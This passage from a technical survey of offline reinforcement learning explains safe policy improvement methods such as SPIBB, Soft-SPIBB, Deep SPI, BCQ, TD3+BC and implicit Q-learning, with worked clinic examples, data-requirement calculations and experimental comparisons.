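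Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within the same environment and maximize the smallest difference:

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{P \in \Xi} \big[\rho(\pi,P) - \rho(\pi_b,P)\big]$$

The baseline scores exactly 0 here, so the best policy cannot score less. The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose there are two possible environments, and one new action beats the baseline by 1 in the first and ties with it in the second, while another ties in the first and wins by 1 in the second. Either action alone guarantees a gain of only 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of one half.

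This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Finding the worst environment for a single policy is easy, because one can choose the worst transition probabilities state by state. With two policies, an unfavorable transition at one state may lower both returns. Which return falls further depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the transitions elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues prove the hardness by encoding Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding variable values that make a logical formula true. Each variable becomes a state, and the choice of transitions there makes the variable true or false. The difference in returns reaches its lowest possible value only if those choices satisfy the formula, so a fast way to find the worst environment would also solve satisfiability quickly.

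The problem becomes tractable if the outcomes of the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then a constant, so only the new policy's worst case has to be considered. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this even when it is not quite true. In a simulation of customers using a website, averaged over 40 runs, the algorithm improved on the baseline even with little data, while a policy computed by trusting the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the algorithm assumes no error for any action. It then reduces to the naive learner, Basic RL.

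Petrik and colleagues also describe two simpler methods. The robust method picks the policy with the best worst-case return. The reward-adjusted method subtracts a penalty proportional to e(s,a) from each reward and finds the best policy under the reduced rewards. Both then apply the strict test and keep the baseline if the new policy fails.

### Count, copy and redistribute

Laroche and colleagues' safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) searches only among policies that match the baseline wherever data are scarce, rather than for the best policy under this criterion. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule as "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it." "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline, not resampling the log.

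The algorithm has four steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the log, and build an estimated model M̂ from the observed transition frequencies and average rewards.
2. Put every pair with a count below a threshold N∧ in the *bootstrapped set*.
3. In each state, copy the baseline's probabilities for the actions in the bootstrapped set. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions and give the total to whichever of them has the highest Q-value.
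4. Recalculate the Q-values of the resulting policy in M̂, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

In the three-treatment example, the log has 900 patients on A, 90 on B and 10 on C. With N∧ = 50, only C is in the bootstrapped set. C keeps its baseline probability of 1%, and the other 99% goes to B, whose observed success rate of 0.70 is higher than A's 0.60. The policy's estimated success rate is 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.702, compared with 0.612 for the baseline. With N∧ = 100, B is also in the set. A is then the only action that can receive the remaining 90%, so the algorithm reproduces the baseline. With N∧ = 5, the set is empty and everyone receives C, as under Basic RL.

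The repetition matters when an earlier decision depends on a later one. In the two-visit version of the example, Q-learning valued a referral at 0.9, above the 80% success rate of immediate treatment, because its calculation had every referred patient getting C. SPIBB with N∧ = 50 values a referral at 0.702, the estimated success rate of the policy that would be used for referred patients, so it treats patients immediately.

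### The safety theorem

Write π for the policy that SPIBB returns, |S| and |A| for the numbers of states and actions, and V_max for an upper bound on the absolute value of the return. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, π falls no more than ζ below the baseline in the true environment, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\rho(\pi,\hat M) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big]$$

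The first term bounds how much model errors can distort the comparison. It scales with V_max because a model error can change the return more when more reward is at stake. For a fixed V_max, it also grows in proportion to the horizon 1/(1−γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95, because errors build up over many steps. The count needed for a given precision therefore grows with the square of the horizon, whereas importance sampling can need exponentially more data as episodes get longer.

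Quadrupling N∧ halves the first term, but it also puts more actions off limits, which tends to reduce the possible gain. The logarithm includes |S||A| because the estimates for all state-action pairs must hold at once, and the leading 2 because the proof covers rewards as well as transitions. The factor 2^|S| counts the possible groups of next states, since the estimated probability of any group could be wrong. Its logarithm is proportional to the number of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues point out in *More for Less* (2023) that this term allows for the worst case, in which an action can lead to any state.

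The bracket is the gain the estimated model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB may choose. If the predicted gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a strict improvement.

The model may be badly wrong for the bootstrapped pairs, so the proof combines steps. It treats each well-observed action the policy takes, together with any bootstrapped actions that follow, as one longer action, which ends when the policy next makes a choice of its own. Every longer action begins with a pair that appears in the log at least N∧ times. The baseline's probabilities govern the rest of it, so if the baseline produced the log, the log provides samples of the complete longer action.

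With probability at least 1−δ, the estimates for all the longer actions are then within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

of the truth, measured as the total error in the discounted next-state probabilities and, for rewards, as a fraction of the largest reward. Errors of this size can shift an allowed policy's return by at most 2εV_max/(1−γ). The new policy's return may be too high in the model by that amount, and the baseline's too low by the same amount. Subtracting both errors from the predicted gain gives

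$$\rho(\pi,M^*) - \rho(\pi_b,M^*) \ge \rho(\pi,\hat M) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat M) - \frac{4\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where M* is the true environment. This is the theorem. The limit on model error applies to every allowed policy at once, so SPIBB can search and certify with the same data. High-Confidence Policy Improvement has to set some aside for a test.

The guarantee is very loose at practical thresholds. For the clinic with N∧ = 50 and δ = 0.05, counting one state and no later steps, the first term is about 1.87 and the predicted gain is 0.09. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the success rate will fall by no more than 1.78, which is uninformative because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1. In practice, users tune N∧.

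### Letting rare actions become rarer

The strict algorithm keeps a rare action at its baseline probability even if the few records of it show poor results. If C had cured three of its ten patients instead of nine, SPIBB with N∧ = 50 would still give it to 1% of patients. Laroche and colleagues therefore tried a relaxed variant in which a bootstrapped action's probability may fall but not rise. It goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. A bootstrapped action receives at most its baseline probability, and the first well-observed action receives all the remaining probability. C's 1% would then go to B.

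Their own example has four actions, two of them in the bootstrapped set:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Bootstrapped? | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | No | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | No | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Neither version gives a₄ more than its original 20%, although it has the highest estimate. Strict SPIBB also keeps a₁ at 10%, while the relaxed version moves that 10% to a₃.

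The safety theorem does not hold for the relaxed variant. An action may look bad in a few records by chance, and once the learner lowers its probability, the longer actions in the proof no longer match what the baseline did. The variant still beat strict SPIBB on both average performance and safety in most of the tests. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the log, since a reasonable baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions and the ones it rarely takes are often worth dropping.

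### Tests on small decision problems

The main tests used problems small enough to compute each policy's true return. Laroche and colleagues generated a random log, trained a policy with each method, calculated its return, and repeated this 100,000 times. They report the mean and the *worst-1% mean*, the average over the 1,000 worst runs. The worst-1% mean is the one that matters for safety, because a hospital or company would normally have only one log and couldn't average over many.

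The first problem was a 5×5 grid. The learner starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner, discounted at γ = 0.95. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% and backward 5%. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. The logs contained between 10 and 10,000 episodes.

Basic RL beat the baseline on average, but its mean did not rise steadily with more data and stayed well below the optimum. Its worst-1% mean was poor, sometimes even with very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log might contain them only once or twice, and Basic RL exploited the chance results in those few records. Relaxed SPIBB tied for the best mean and stayed above the baseline in the worst-1% mean. Strict SPIBB was slightly behind and fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and logs of ten episodes.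 With N∧ = 20, both were more conservative on small logs but still came close to the optimum on large ones.

The rival methods had trouble with their safety settings:

- **High-Confidence Policy Improvement** was nearly safe, but the best compromise that the researchers found was δ = 0.9. That allows a 90% chance of failure, which is hardly a safety level.
- **The robust method** learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful and the model was therefore most certain, and ignored the goal. It did worse than Basic RL.
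- **The reward-adjusted method** matched relaxed SPIBB on average when its penalty setting was 0.003, but had some catastrophic runs on small logs. At 0.002 or below it behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 or above it avoided the goal.

The policies from the robust and reward-adjusted methods never passed the safety test, so both methods would always have returned the baseline if used as designed. Laroche and colleagues report the two methods' results without the test, so the comparison shows how well these methods choose policies but gives little evidence about the safety of the complete procedures.

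The theorem requires the baseline to have produced the log. To test SPIBB without this condition, the researchers also used logs from a policy that moved at random. SPIBB still beat its rivals on the worst-1% mean, but neither version was completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the log had 20 episodes or fewer. Strict SPIBB was now slightly ahead of the relaxed version, as expected if the relaxed version's advantage came from the baseline's tendency to choose good actions. Basic RL became safe at 100 episodes because the random policy tried the actions more evenly.

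A second set of tests used randomly generated problems with 50 states (the paper's appendix gives 25), four actions per state and four possible next states for each action. The baselines ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal, Basic RL and the reward-adjusted method did best on both measures, and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. When it was nine-tenths of the way, relaxed SPIBB had the best mean, and only the two SPIBB versions were safe by the worst-1% mean. SPIBB therefore helps most when the baseline is already good and a careless change could do more damage.

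*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the random-problem test with 10,000 runs per method and added a task in which a boat must stay near a waterfall without going over. Methods that lower value estimates generally performed better on average, while methods that restrict the policy, including SPIBB, did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. This supports the original finding about safety, but not relaxed SPIBB's lead in average performance.

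None of this tests the theorem's numerical guarantee. In the grid with N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, although returns there cannot exceed 1. By Scholl and colleagues' formula, a useful guarantee for the 25-state boat task would need an N∧ of roughly two million. The researchers also chose N∧ by checking policies in the true environment, which someone with only logged data cannot do.

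### Counting when states never repeat

With continuous measurements, almost every state-action pair has a count of zero or one. Laroche and colleagues' neural version, SPIBB-DQN, replaces exact counts with *pseudo-counts*, which give partial credit for similar records. The pseudo-count of a pair (s,a) is

$$\tilde N(s,a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \max\big(0,\ 1 - d(s,s_i)\big)$$

where the sum runs over logged steps with the same action and d is the straight-line distance between states. A record at distance 0.2 adds 0.8 to the count, and one at distance 1 or more adds nothing.

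The network then trains like ordinary deep Q-learning (DQN), but with a different target. Writing 𝔅 for the bootstrapped set, the target for a logged step from s to s′ is

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a' \in \mathfrak{B}(s')} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a') \;+\; \gamma \Big(\sum_{a' \notin \mathfrak{B}(s')} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\Big) \max_{a' \notin \mathfrak{B}(s')} Q(s',a')$$

The first sum weights the values of rare actions by the baseline's probabilities. The last term gives the remaining probability to the best well-observed action. An inflated estimate for a rare action therefore affects the target only in proportion to how often the baseline takes that action. The method is ordinary DQN when the threshold N∧ is 0 and reproduces the baseline when the threshold is infinite. In a finite problem with exact counts, these targets lead to the same Q-values as strict SPIBB. The neural version has no safety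 theorem, because the network approximates the values and the pseudo-counts depend on the choice of distance.

Laroche and colleagues tested it on a simulated helicopter that has to land near a target. The state consists of two position and two velocity coordinates, and the nine actions apply thrust in different directions. Landing earns a reward of up to 10 points, depending on accuracy, and flying too fast ends the episode with a reward of −1. The baseline came from a DQN agent that they stopped training early. They created 20 logs of each size and trained 15 times on each log, for 300 runs per size, and reported the mean of all runs and the mean of the worst 10%.

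Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline. With 10,000 logged steps, its mean was −0.5, and its worst-10% mean was as low as the task allows. Training on the same log with different random seeds also produced very different policies. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1, and in the worst-10% mean with thresholds of 8 or more. The reward-adjusted method stayed far below the baseline at every penalty the researchers tried.

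The researchers also varied the random noise in the helicopter's movement while keeping the same baseline and 10,000 logged steps. With less noise, the baseline performed better and was harder for SPIBB-DQN to improve on. At higher noise levels no method could aim well, but SPIBB-DQN still improved safely on the baseline. These results depend on a measure of distance between states that suits the task. The researchers chose this task partly because helicopters with similar positions and speeds respond similarly to the same thrust. Patients with similar blood pressure and heart rate may respond very differently to the same drug, in which case a pseudo-count based on those measurements would overstate how much relevant data the log contains for each patient.

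## Later versions of baseline bootstrapping and the data they need

SPIBB treats each state-action pair as either known or unknown. With a threshold of 50, it keeps an action with 49 records at its baseline probability, but one more record lets the learner choose that action every time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced this cutoff with a budget.

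### A budget for change

Their method, Soft-SPIBB, gives each pair an error limit e(s,a) that shrinks as its number of records N(s,a) grows. The new policy π may depart from the baseline π_b on any action, as long as in every state

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon, \qquad e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

Here ε is a budget that the user sets. Changing an action's probability uses little of the budget if the action is common in the data, and a lot if it is rare.

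In the clinic, with δ = 0.05, the error limits are 0.10 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.98 for C. Moving a patient from A to C uses about two and a half times as much of the error budget as moving one to B, but the estimated gain is three times as large. With a budget of 0.1, the learner therefore moves patients only to C, whose share rises from 1% to 10.2%. SPIBB with a threshold of 50 would keep C at 1% and move all of A's patients to B. The soft version gives the rare treatment to more patients but changes the policy much less overall. Its guarantee is also tighter here. In a one-step problem the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus ε, so with 95% confidence the success rate falls by no more than 0.072, compared with 1.78 under SPIBB's theorem.

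Problems with many steps are harder to bound, and Nadjahi and colleagues offer two theorems. The first requires the new policy to favor actions that are better than the baseline's average in every state, judged by the baseline's own Q-values. Soft-SPIBB meets that condition only if it stops after a single round of improvement. The second theorem covers the full algorithm but assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast from one step to the next:

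$$\sum_{s',a'} e_P(s',a')\,\pi_b(a' \mid s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) \le \kappa\, e_P(s,a), \qquad \kappa < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The error limit e_P is larger than e but shrinks in the same way with more records. The proof adds up discounted uncertainty over all future steps. If uncertainty grows by a factor of κ per step and discounting multiplies it by γ, the sum is finite only when κγ is below 1.

### Where the proof fails

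Scholl and colleagues found a very simple environment that breaks the assumption. Its first state has one action, which leads to one of n next states with equal probability. If the log contains N visits to the first state, each next state has about N/n. Error limits shrink with the square root of the count, so a next state's limit is about √n times the first state's. The assumption fails once √n exceeds 1/γ, so two next states are enough when γ = 0.95.

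Scholl and colleagues also checked the randomly generated problems on which Nadjahi and colleagues had tested Soft-SPIBB. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and log for which the assumption held at every state-action pair. The guarantee doesn't apply without the assumption, but the algorithm can still perform well. In their own tests, Soft-SPIBB did better than the original SPIBB.

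Their repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and enforces the first theorem's condition in every round. It estimates the value of each state-action pair by averaging the logged returns that followed it. In every state, the average of these values under the new policy must be at least the average under the baseline. Nadjahi and colleagues had taken the values from the estimated model, but those are not averages of independent outcomes, which their error bound requires.

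With probability at least 1−δ, the repaired policy's return then falls by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where G_max is the largest absolute return that a single run can produce. The proof writes the difference between the two policies as a sum over the states that the new policy visits. In each state, it multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's true value under the baseline. If the observed averages replace the true values, the sum cannot be negative, because the algorithm enforces exactly that. The replacement causes an error of at most εG_max per step, and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1−γ).

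### Two million records per action

The boat task shows how much data these guarantees need. The river is a 5×5 grid. The boat has five actions and returns to the start if it goes over the waterfall. The baseline steers toward the middle of the river but acts at random 20% of the time, and it earns a return of 29.5. A fully random policy earns 20.7, and the best policy earns 43.1.

Scholl and colleagues asked what threshold N∧ the original SPIBB theorem requires for a tolerance of ζ = 8. Leaving out the predicted gain, as they do, and solving the theorem for N∧ gives

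$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

With V_max = 20, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 80,000 × 25.85, or about 2.07 million records for each pair that the learner may change. Scholl and colleagues report 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95, so they probably entered the confidence level instead of the failure probability.

The baseline takes each action it doesn't prefer about 4% of the time, so SPIBB would need about 52 million visits to a state before it could treat such an action as known there. Even then, the guarantee would be weak. It would allow performance to fall by 8, which would leave the boat at 21.5, barely better than acting at random. Reducing the tolerance from 8 to 1 would require 64 times as much data.

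Scholl and colleagues therefore left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees. They compared an older method, DUIPI, with two versions of the repaired algorithm, one using Hoeffding's inequality and the other using Maurer and Pontil's variance-based inequality. DUIPI estimates the variance of each Q-value by passing it through the Bellman equation, then lowers the Q-value by a multiple of its standard deviation. They chose settings that should make the bounds hold in at least 99% of runs, and ran each method 10,000 times.

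| Steps in the log | Repaired, Hoeffding: worst-1% mean | Repaired, Maurer and Pontil: worst-1% mean | Repaired, both: guaranteed return | DUIPI: worst-1% mean | DUIPI: guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
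| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

All the bounds held in every run, which suggests that they are looser than necessary. The repaired algorithm's guarantee depends only on the budget, so it stays at 21.5 even though more data let the policy change further within that budget. Halving the budget raises the guarantee to 25.5 but lowers the worst-1% mean at a million steps from 35.4 to 33.2.

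DUIPI's bound rises with the data and reaches the baseline's return at 100,000 steps. With up to 50,000 steps, the method only reproduces the baseline without its random actions. Its bound is also less well justified, because it assumes that the uncertainty about each Q-value is normally distributed and that the estimates are uncorrelated. The repaired algorithm's theorem makes neither assumption, but it requires independent returns for each state-action pair. That condition can hold only approximately in the river task, which is one continuous run where the returns from nearby visits overlap.

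### The average run and the worst runs

Scholl and colleagues also tuned the methods for performance, ignoring the guarantees. In these tests, methods that lower value estimates had the best mean performance, most clearly with large logs, and the reward-adjusted method had the highest mean on the river. In the worst 1% of runs, methods that restrict the policy did best on the river. They also led on the random problems with smaller logs, but DUIPI overtook them with larger ones.

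A likely reason is that a rare action's estimate can be so high by chance that the action still looks best after the penalty, and the learner may then take it every time. A restriction limits how often the learner can take that action, however good it looks. The same limit lowers performance in the many runs where the high estimate was right.

Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, was the best restrictive method on both measures, but it has no safety theorem. The repaired algorithm did slightly worse than the unproven version it came from, and the two original SPIBB algorithms came last among the restrictive methods. Basic RL, the naive learner, did worse than several cautious methods even on the mean. As in the original SPIBB tests, the researchers used the true environment to choose each method's settings, so all these results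 are somewhat optimistic.

### Needing fewer records

Part of SPIBB's data requirement comes from the term 2^|S|. Wienhöft and colleagues avoid it by breaking an action with many possible outcomes into a series of steps with two outcomes each. As Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, restate the result, the required threshold becomes at most

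$$N_\wedge \le \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

They print ζ without the square, apparently by mistake. On the river, their bound lowers the requirement from 2.07 million to about 1.18 million. A second bound by Wienhöft and colleagues replaces a general inequality with the exact distribution for a two-outcome estimate, which lowers the requirement to roughly 870,000. The saving grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states and five actions, the new logarithm is about 32 times smaller than the old one. But better statistics for single transitions don't reduce the factor in front of the logarithm, 80,000 on the river, which comes from the tolerance and the horizon.

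Another way to save data is to use each record to learn about many states. Simão and Spaan did this in 2019 with factored models, which describe a state by several variables and specify which variables influence each other. For example, ten yes-or-no measurements define 1,024 possible patient states. If each measurement's next value depends only on itself and one other, the learner needs just 40 probabilities per treatment, four for each measurement, and every patient's record helps estimate ten of them. The saving depends on having the right list of influences. In a companion paper, Simão and Spaan also address how to learn that structure.

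Engelen and colleagues generalize the idea by letting the user mark which transitions share the same probability, such as the chance of slipping on any square of an icy grid. The user doesn't have to know the probability, and the algorithm pools the counts for those transitions. If the data contains ten records of a move on each of 25 squares, SPIBB treats the move as rare on every square, while the pooled version uses all 250 records to estimate the chance of slipping.

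They also remove some actions before looking at any data. For each state, they calculate the return the learner could guarantee even if every chance event had its worst outcome. If an action leads to less than this even with the best outcomes, no optimal policy uses it, whatever the true probabilities are. A more exact form of this test was impractical because one solver took six hours to check a single state-action pair and another had not finished after twelve.

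Engelen and colleagues ran 1,024 repetitions on each of five small tasks. Pooling improved data efficiency by more than two orders of magnitude on a grid and on a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent. Removing actions improved it by about two orders of magnitude on a taxi task and on Pac-Man, and had no effect on the other three. But pooling also made the worst runs worse on some tasks, because a single wrong estimate now affected many decisions. On rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this problem and kept the gain in data efficiency. The losses stayed within the theorem's bound, but the bound is loose. On the taxi task it allows a loss of about 2,895, when delivering a passenger in the standard version of that task earns 20.

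The savings thus make SPIBB learn sooner at hand-picked thresholds, but those thresholds remain far below what a tight guarantee requires. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) combine SPIBB with a filter on dangerous actions and still call the required counts "prohibitively large".

### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which hospital records don't contain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses the observed action frequencies instead. If physicians gave a drug to 30 of 100 patients in some state, the estimated baseline gives it in that state with probability 0.3.

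The new policy must still be compared with the true baseline, so the tolerance grows from ζ to

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

and the failure probability from δ to δ + 2δ′. R_max is the largest reward in one step, and n is the number of episodes. Steps within an episode don't count separately, because each state depends on the ones before it. No setting of SPIBB can shrink the added term. If one could, Simão and colleagues point out, a user could take an empty log, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do as well as that policy. Part of the proof treats the estimated baseline as the policy that produced the log, because no other policy is likelier to have done so. They argue for this step in words and don't derive it.

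This bound is also loose. For the random problems with 50 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95, δ′ = 0.025 and 2,000 episodes, the added term is about 16, although returns cannot exceed 1. The estimated baseline still worked well on those problems, and its average results over 250,000 runs were slightly better than those of the true baseline. Simão and colleagues suggest that the learner exploits the estimate in states where it happens to favor good actions and can avoid states where it favors bad ones.

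The helicopter task, where states never repeat exactly, was harder. A neural network estimated the baseline from the log, and the researchers trained each method on 1,000 logs of each size. The true baseline's return was 2.27.

| Method | Baseline | Mean, 3,000 steps | Runs above baseline | Mean, 10,000 steps | Runs above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | True | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
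| SPIBB | Estimated | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB | True | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Estimated | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Reward-adjusted | None | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |

With 10,000 steps, SPIBB loses little performance when the baseline is unknown and has to be estimated. With 3,000, it performs worse than the true baseline in about four runs out of ten, because in most situations it can only copy the estimated baseline, which averaged 1.47 and is itself worse than the true one.

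SPIBB also assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) extends it to settings where the learner sees only part of the state. A finite-state controller is a policy with a small memory that it updates after each observation, such as whether a patient has already reacted badly to a drug. Each combination of observation and memory is treated as a state, so the same records are spread over more states. For large problems, Engelen and colleagues point to a version by Castellini and colleagues (2023) that uses Monte Carlo tree search. It saves computation by sampling possible futures from the current state instead of calculating values for every state in advance, but the learner still needs enough records of each action before it may depart from the baseline. Other versions handle several objectives or environments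 that change over time.

### Small steps with fresh data

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, take the idea out of the offline setting. Their learner acts in the environment, trains a neural network to predict rewards and next states, and improves its policy in small steps. Each new policy π′ has to stay close to the current one, π, for every action:

$$2 - C \le \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} \le C, \qquad 1 < C < 2$$

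This rule allows the same proportional change to every action, whereas SPIBB sets each action's limit by counting its records. The rule relies on new data to correct mistakes. With the constant C set to 1.01, the clinic's treatment C could go from 1% of patients to 1.01% in one update. Reaching half of the patients would take almost 400 updates, and the clinic would see new results for the treatment after each one.

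The main theorem resembles SPIBB's. The true gain from an update is at least the gain the network predicts, minus an error term that grows with the length of the episodes and with the network's average prediction error on the states the current policy encounters. SPIBB's proof requires an accurate estimate for every action the learner may change, which is impractical when the states are images, but a network can be trained to minimize an average error. The theorem holds only if no action's probability grows by a factor of 1/γ or more, so with γ = 0.99 each update can raise a probability by at most about 1%.

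The practical algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways. It builds on PPO, a widely used method that removes the incentive to change the policy beyond a limit, commonly 10 or 20%, but doesn't enforce that limit. It also updates the policy and the network's internal description of states together, while the theorem holds that description fixed during each update. Delgrange and colleagues report that, on 57 Atari games with added randomness, the algorithm scored better overall than PPO and than PPO with the same prediction losses added in the usual way. A variant that trained its policy on futures predicted by the network, the use the theorem most directly describes, had a lower median score than either of these baselines.

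Deep SPI no longer guarantees anything before deployment. Its main theorem has no failure probability that a user can calculate from a fixed log, although an appendix adds a version with confidence bounds. Each guarantee compares a policy only with the one just before it, so a series of small permitted losses could leave the learner with a much worse policy than it started with. The learner also has to use every intermediate policy to collect the next batch of data, which in a clinic would mean treating patients with each of those policies.

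## Other ways to discourage untested actions

SPIBB needs a count for every action, and counts are of little use when actions are continuous, such as a drug dose or the force on a robot's joint. Methods that restrict the choice of action, change the training target or reduce the reward can do without them.

### Staying close to the logged actions

Fujimoto and colleagues built BCQ after their experiments on extrapolation error. BCQ first trains a generative model that produces actions similar to those in the log for a given state. The policy draws several candidates from this model, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

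BCQ becomes less cautious as the number of candidates grows. With a single candidate, it roughly copies the behavior policy. If the clinic drew ten candidate treatments per patient from the old policy, C would be among them for 9.6% of patients, and BCQ would choose it for all of those patients because of its 0.9 estimate. With 100 candidates, 63% of patients would receive C. BCQ also fails if the generative model produces actions that are not in the log, since the policy may then pick one with an inflated value.

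Fujimoto and Gu made a simpler change in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method, TD3+BC, starts from TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate in its targets. It then adds an imitation term (BC stands for behavior cloning), so the policy minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2\big]$$

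where D is the log. The first term favors actions with high estimates, and the second penalizes distance from the logged action. Dividing λ by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance the same if someone rescales the rewards. Fujimoto and Gu report that this matched more complicated methods at less than half the computation.

When the action is a single dose, setting the derivative to zero gives a policy dose equal to the average logged dose plus λ/2 times the slope of Q. If physicians gave half of a group of similar patients 10 mg and the other half 30 mg, the average is 20 mg, which nobody received, and the Q term adjusts the policy's dose from there. The penalty also gives bad logged decisions the same weight as good ones.

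ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds later design improvements to TD3+BC and also applies the imitation penalty to the value target. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025), Jackson, Berdica and colleagues compared ten methods on nine logs from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated tasks. They fixed each method's range of settings and counted the test episodes used for tuning. ReBRAC came first on five logs for at least one tuning budget, and implicit Q-learning did so on four, but neither did well on all nine.

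### Learning only from actions in the log

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never evaluates an unlogged action while it learns values. Where Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, IQL uses V(s′), an estimate of what the better logged actions there are worth. It fits two functions:

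$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and τ is now a number between 0.5 and 1. With τ = 0.9, actions worth more than V pull it up with weight 0.9, while actions worth less pull it down with weight 0.1. V settles at a value called an expectile. For the three treatments, whose Q-values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, it comes to:

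| τ | V |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (the mean) | 0.612 |
| 0.9 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 0.755 |
| 0.999 | 0.874 |

In the two-visit version, where immediate treatment succeeds 80% of the time, IQL makes the right choice at the first three settings of τ. At τ = 0.999 it refers everyone, as Q-learning did. V depends on the proportions in the log, not its size, so it would be the same if 1,000 patients out of 100,000 had received C. Therefore, τ limits optimism without measuring uncertainty.

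IQL takes the expectile of Q-values because each Q-value already averages over good and bad luck. If it took the expectile of the clinic's individual recoveries and failures instead, τ = 0.9 would give 0.93, which is higher than any treatment's observed recovery rate.

IQL obtains a policy by imitating the logged actions, weighting each one by exp(α(Q − V)). With α = 10, the clinic's policy becomes 67% A, 18% B and 15% C. A neural network trained this way can still output an unlogged action in an unfamiliar state.

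### Taking the lowest of several estimates

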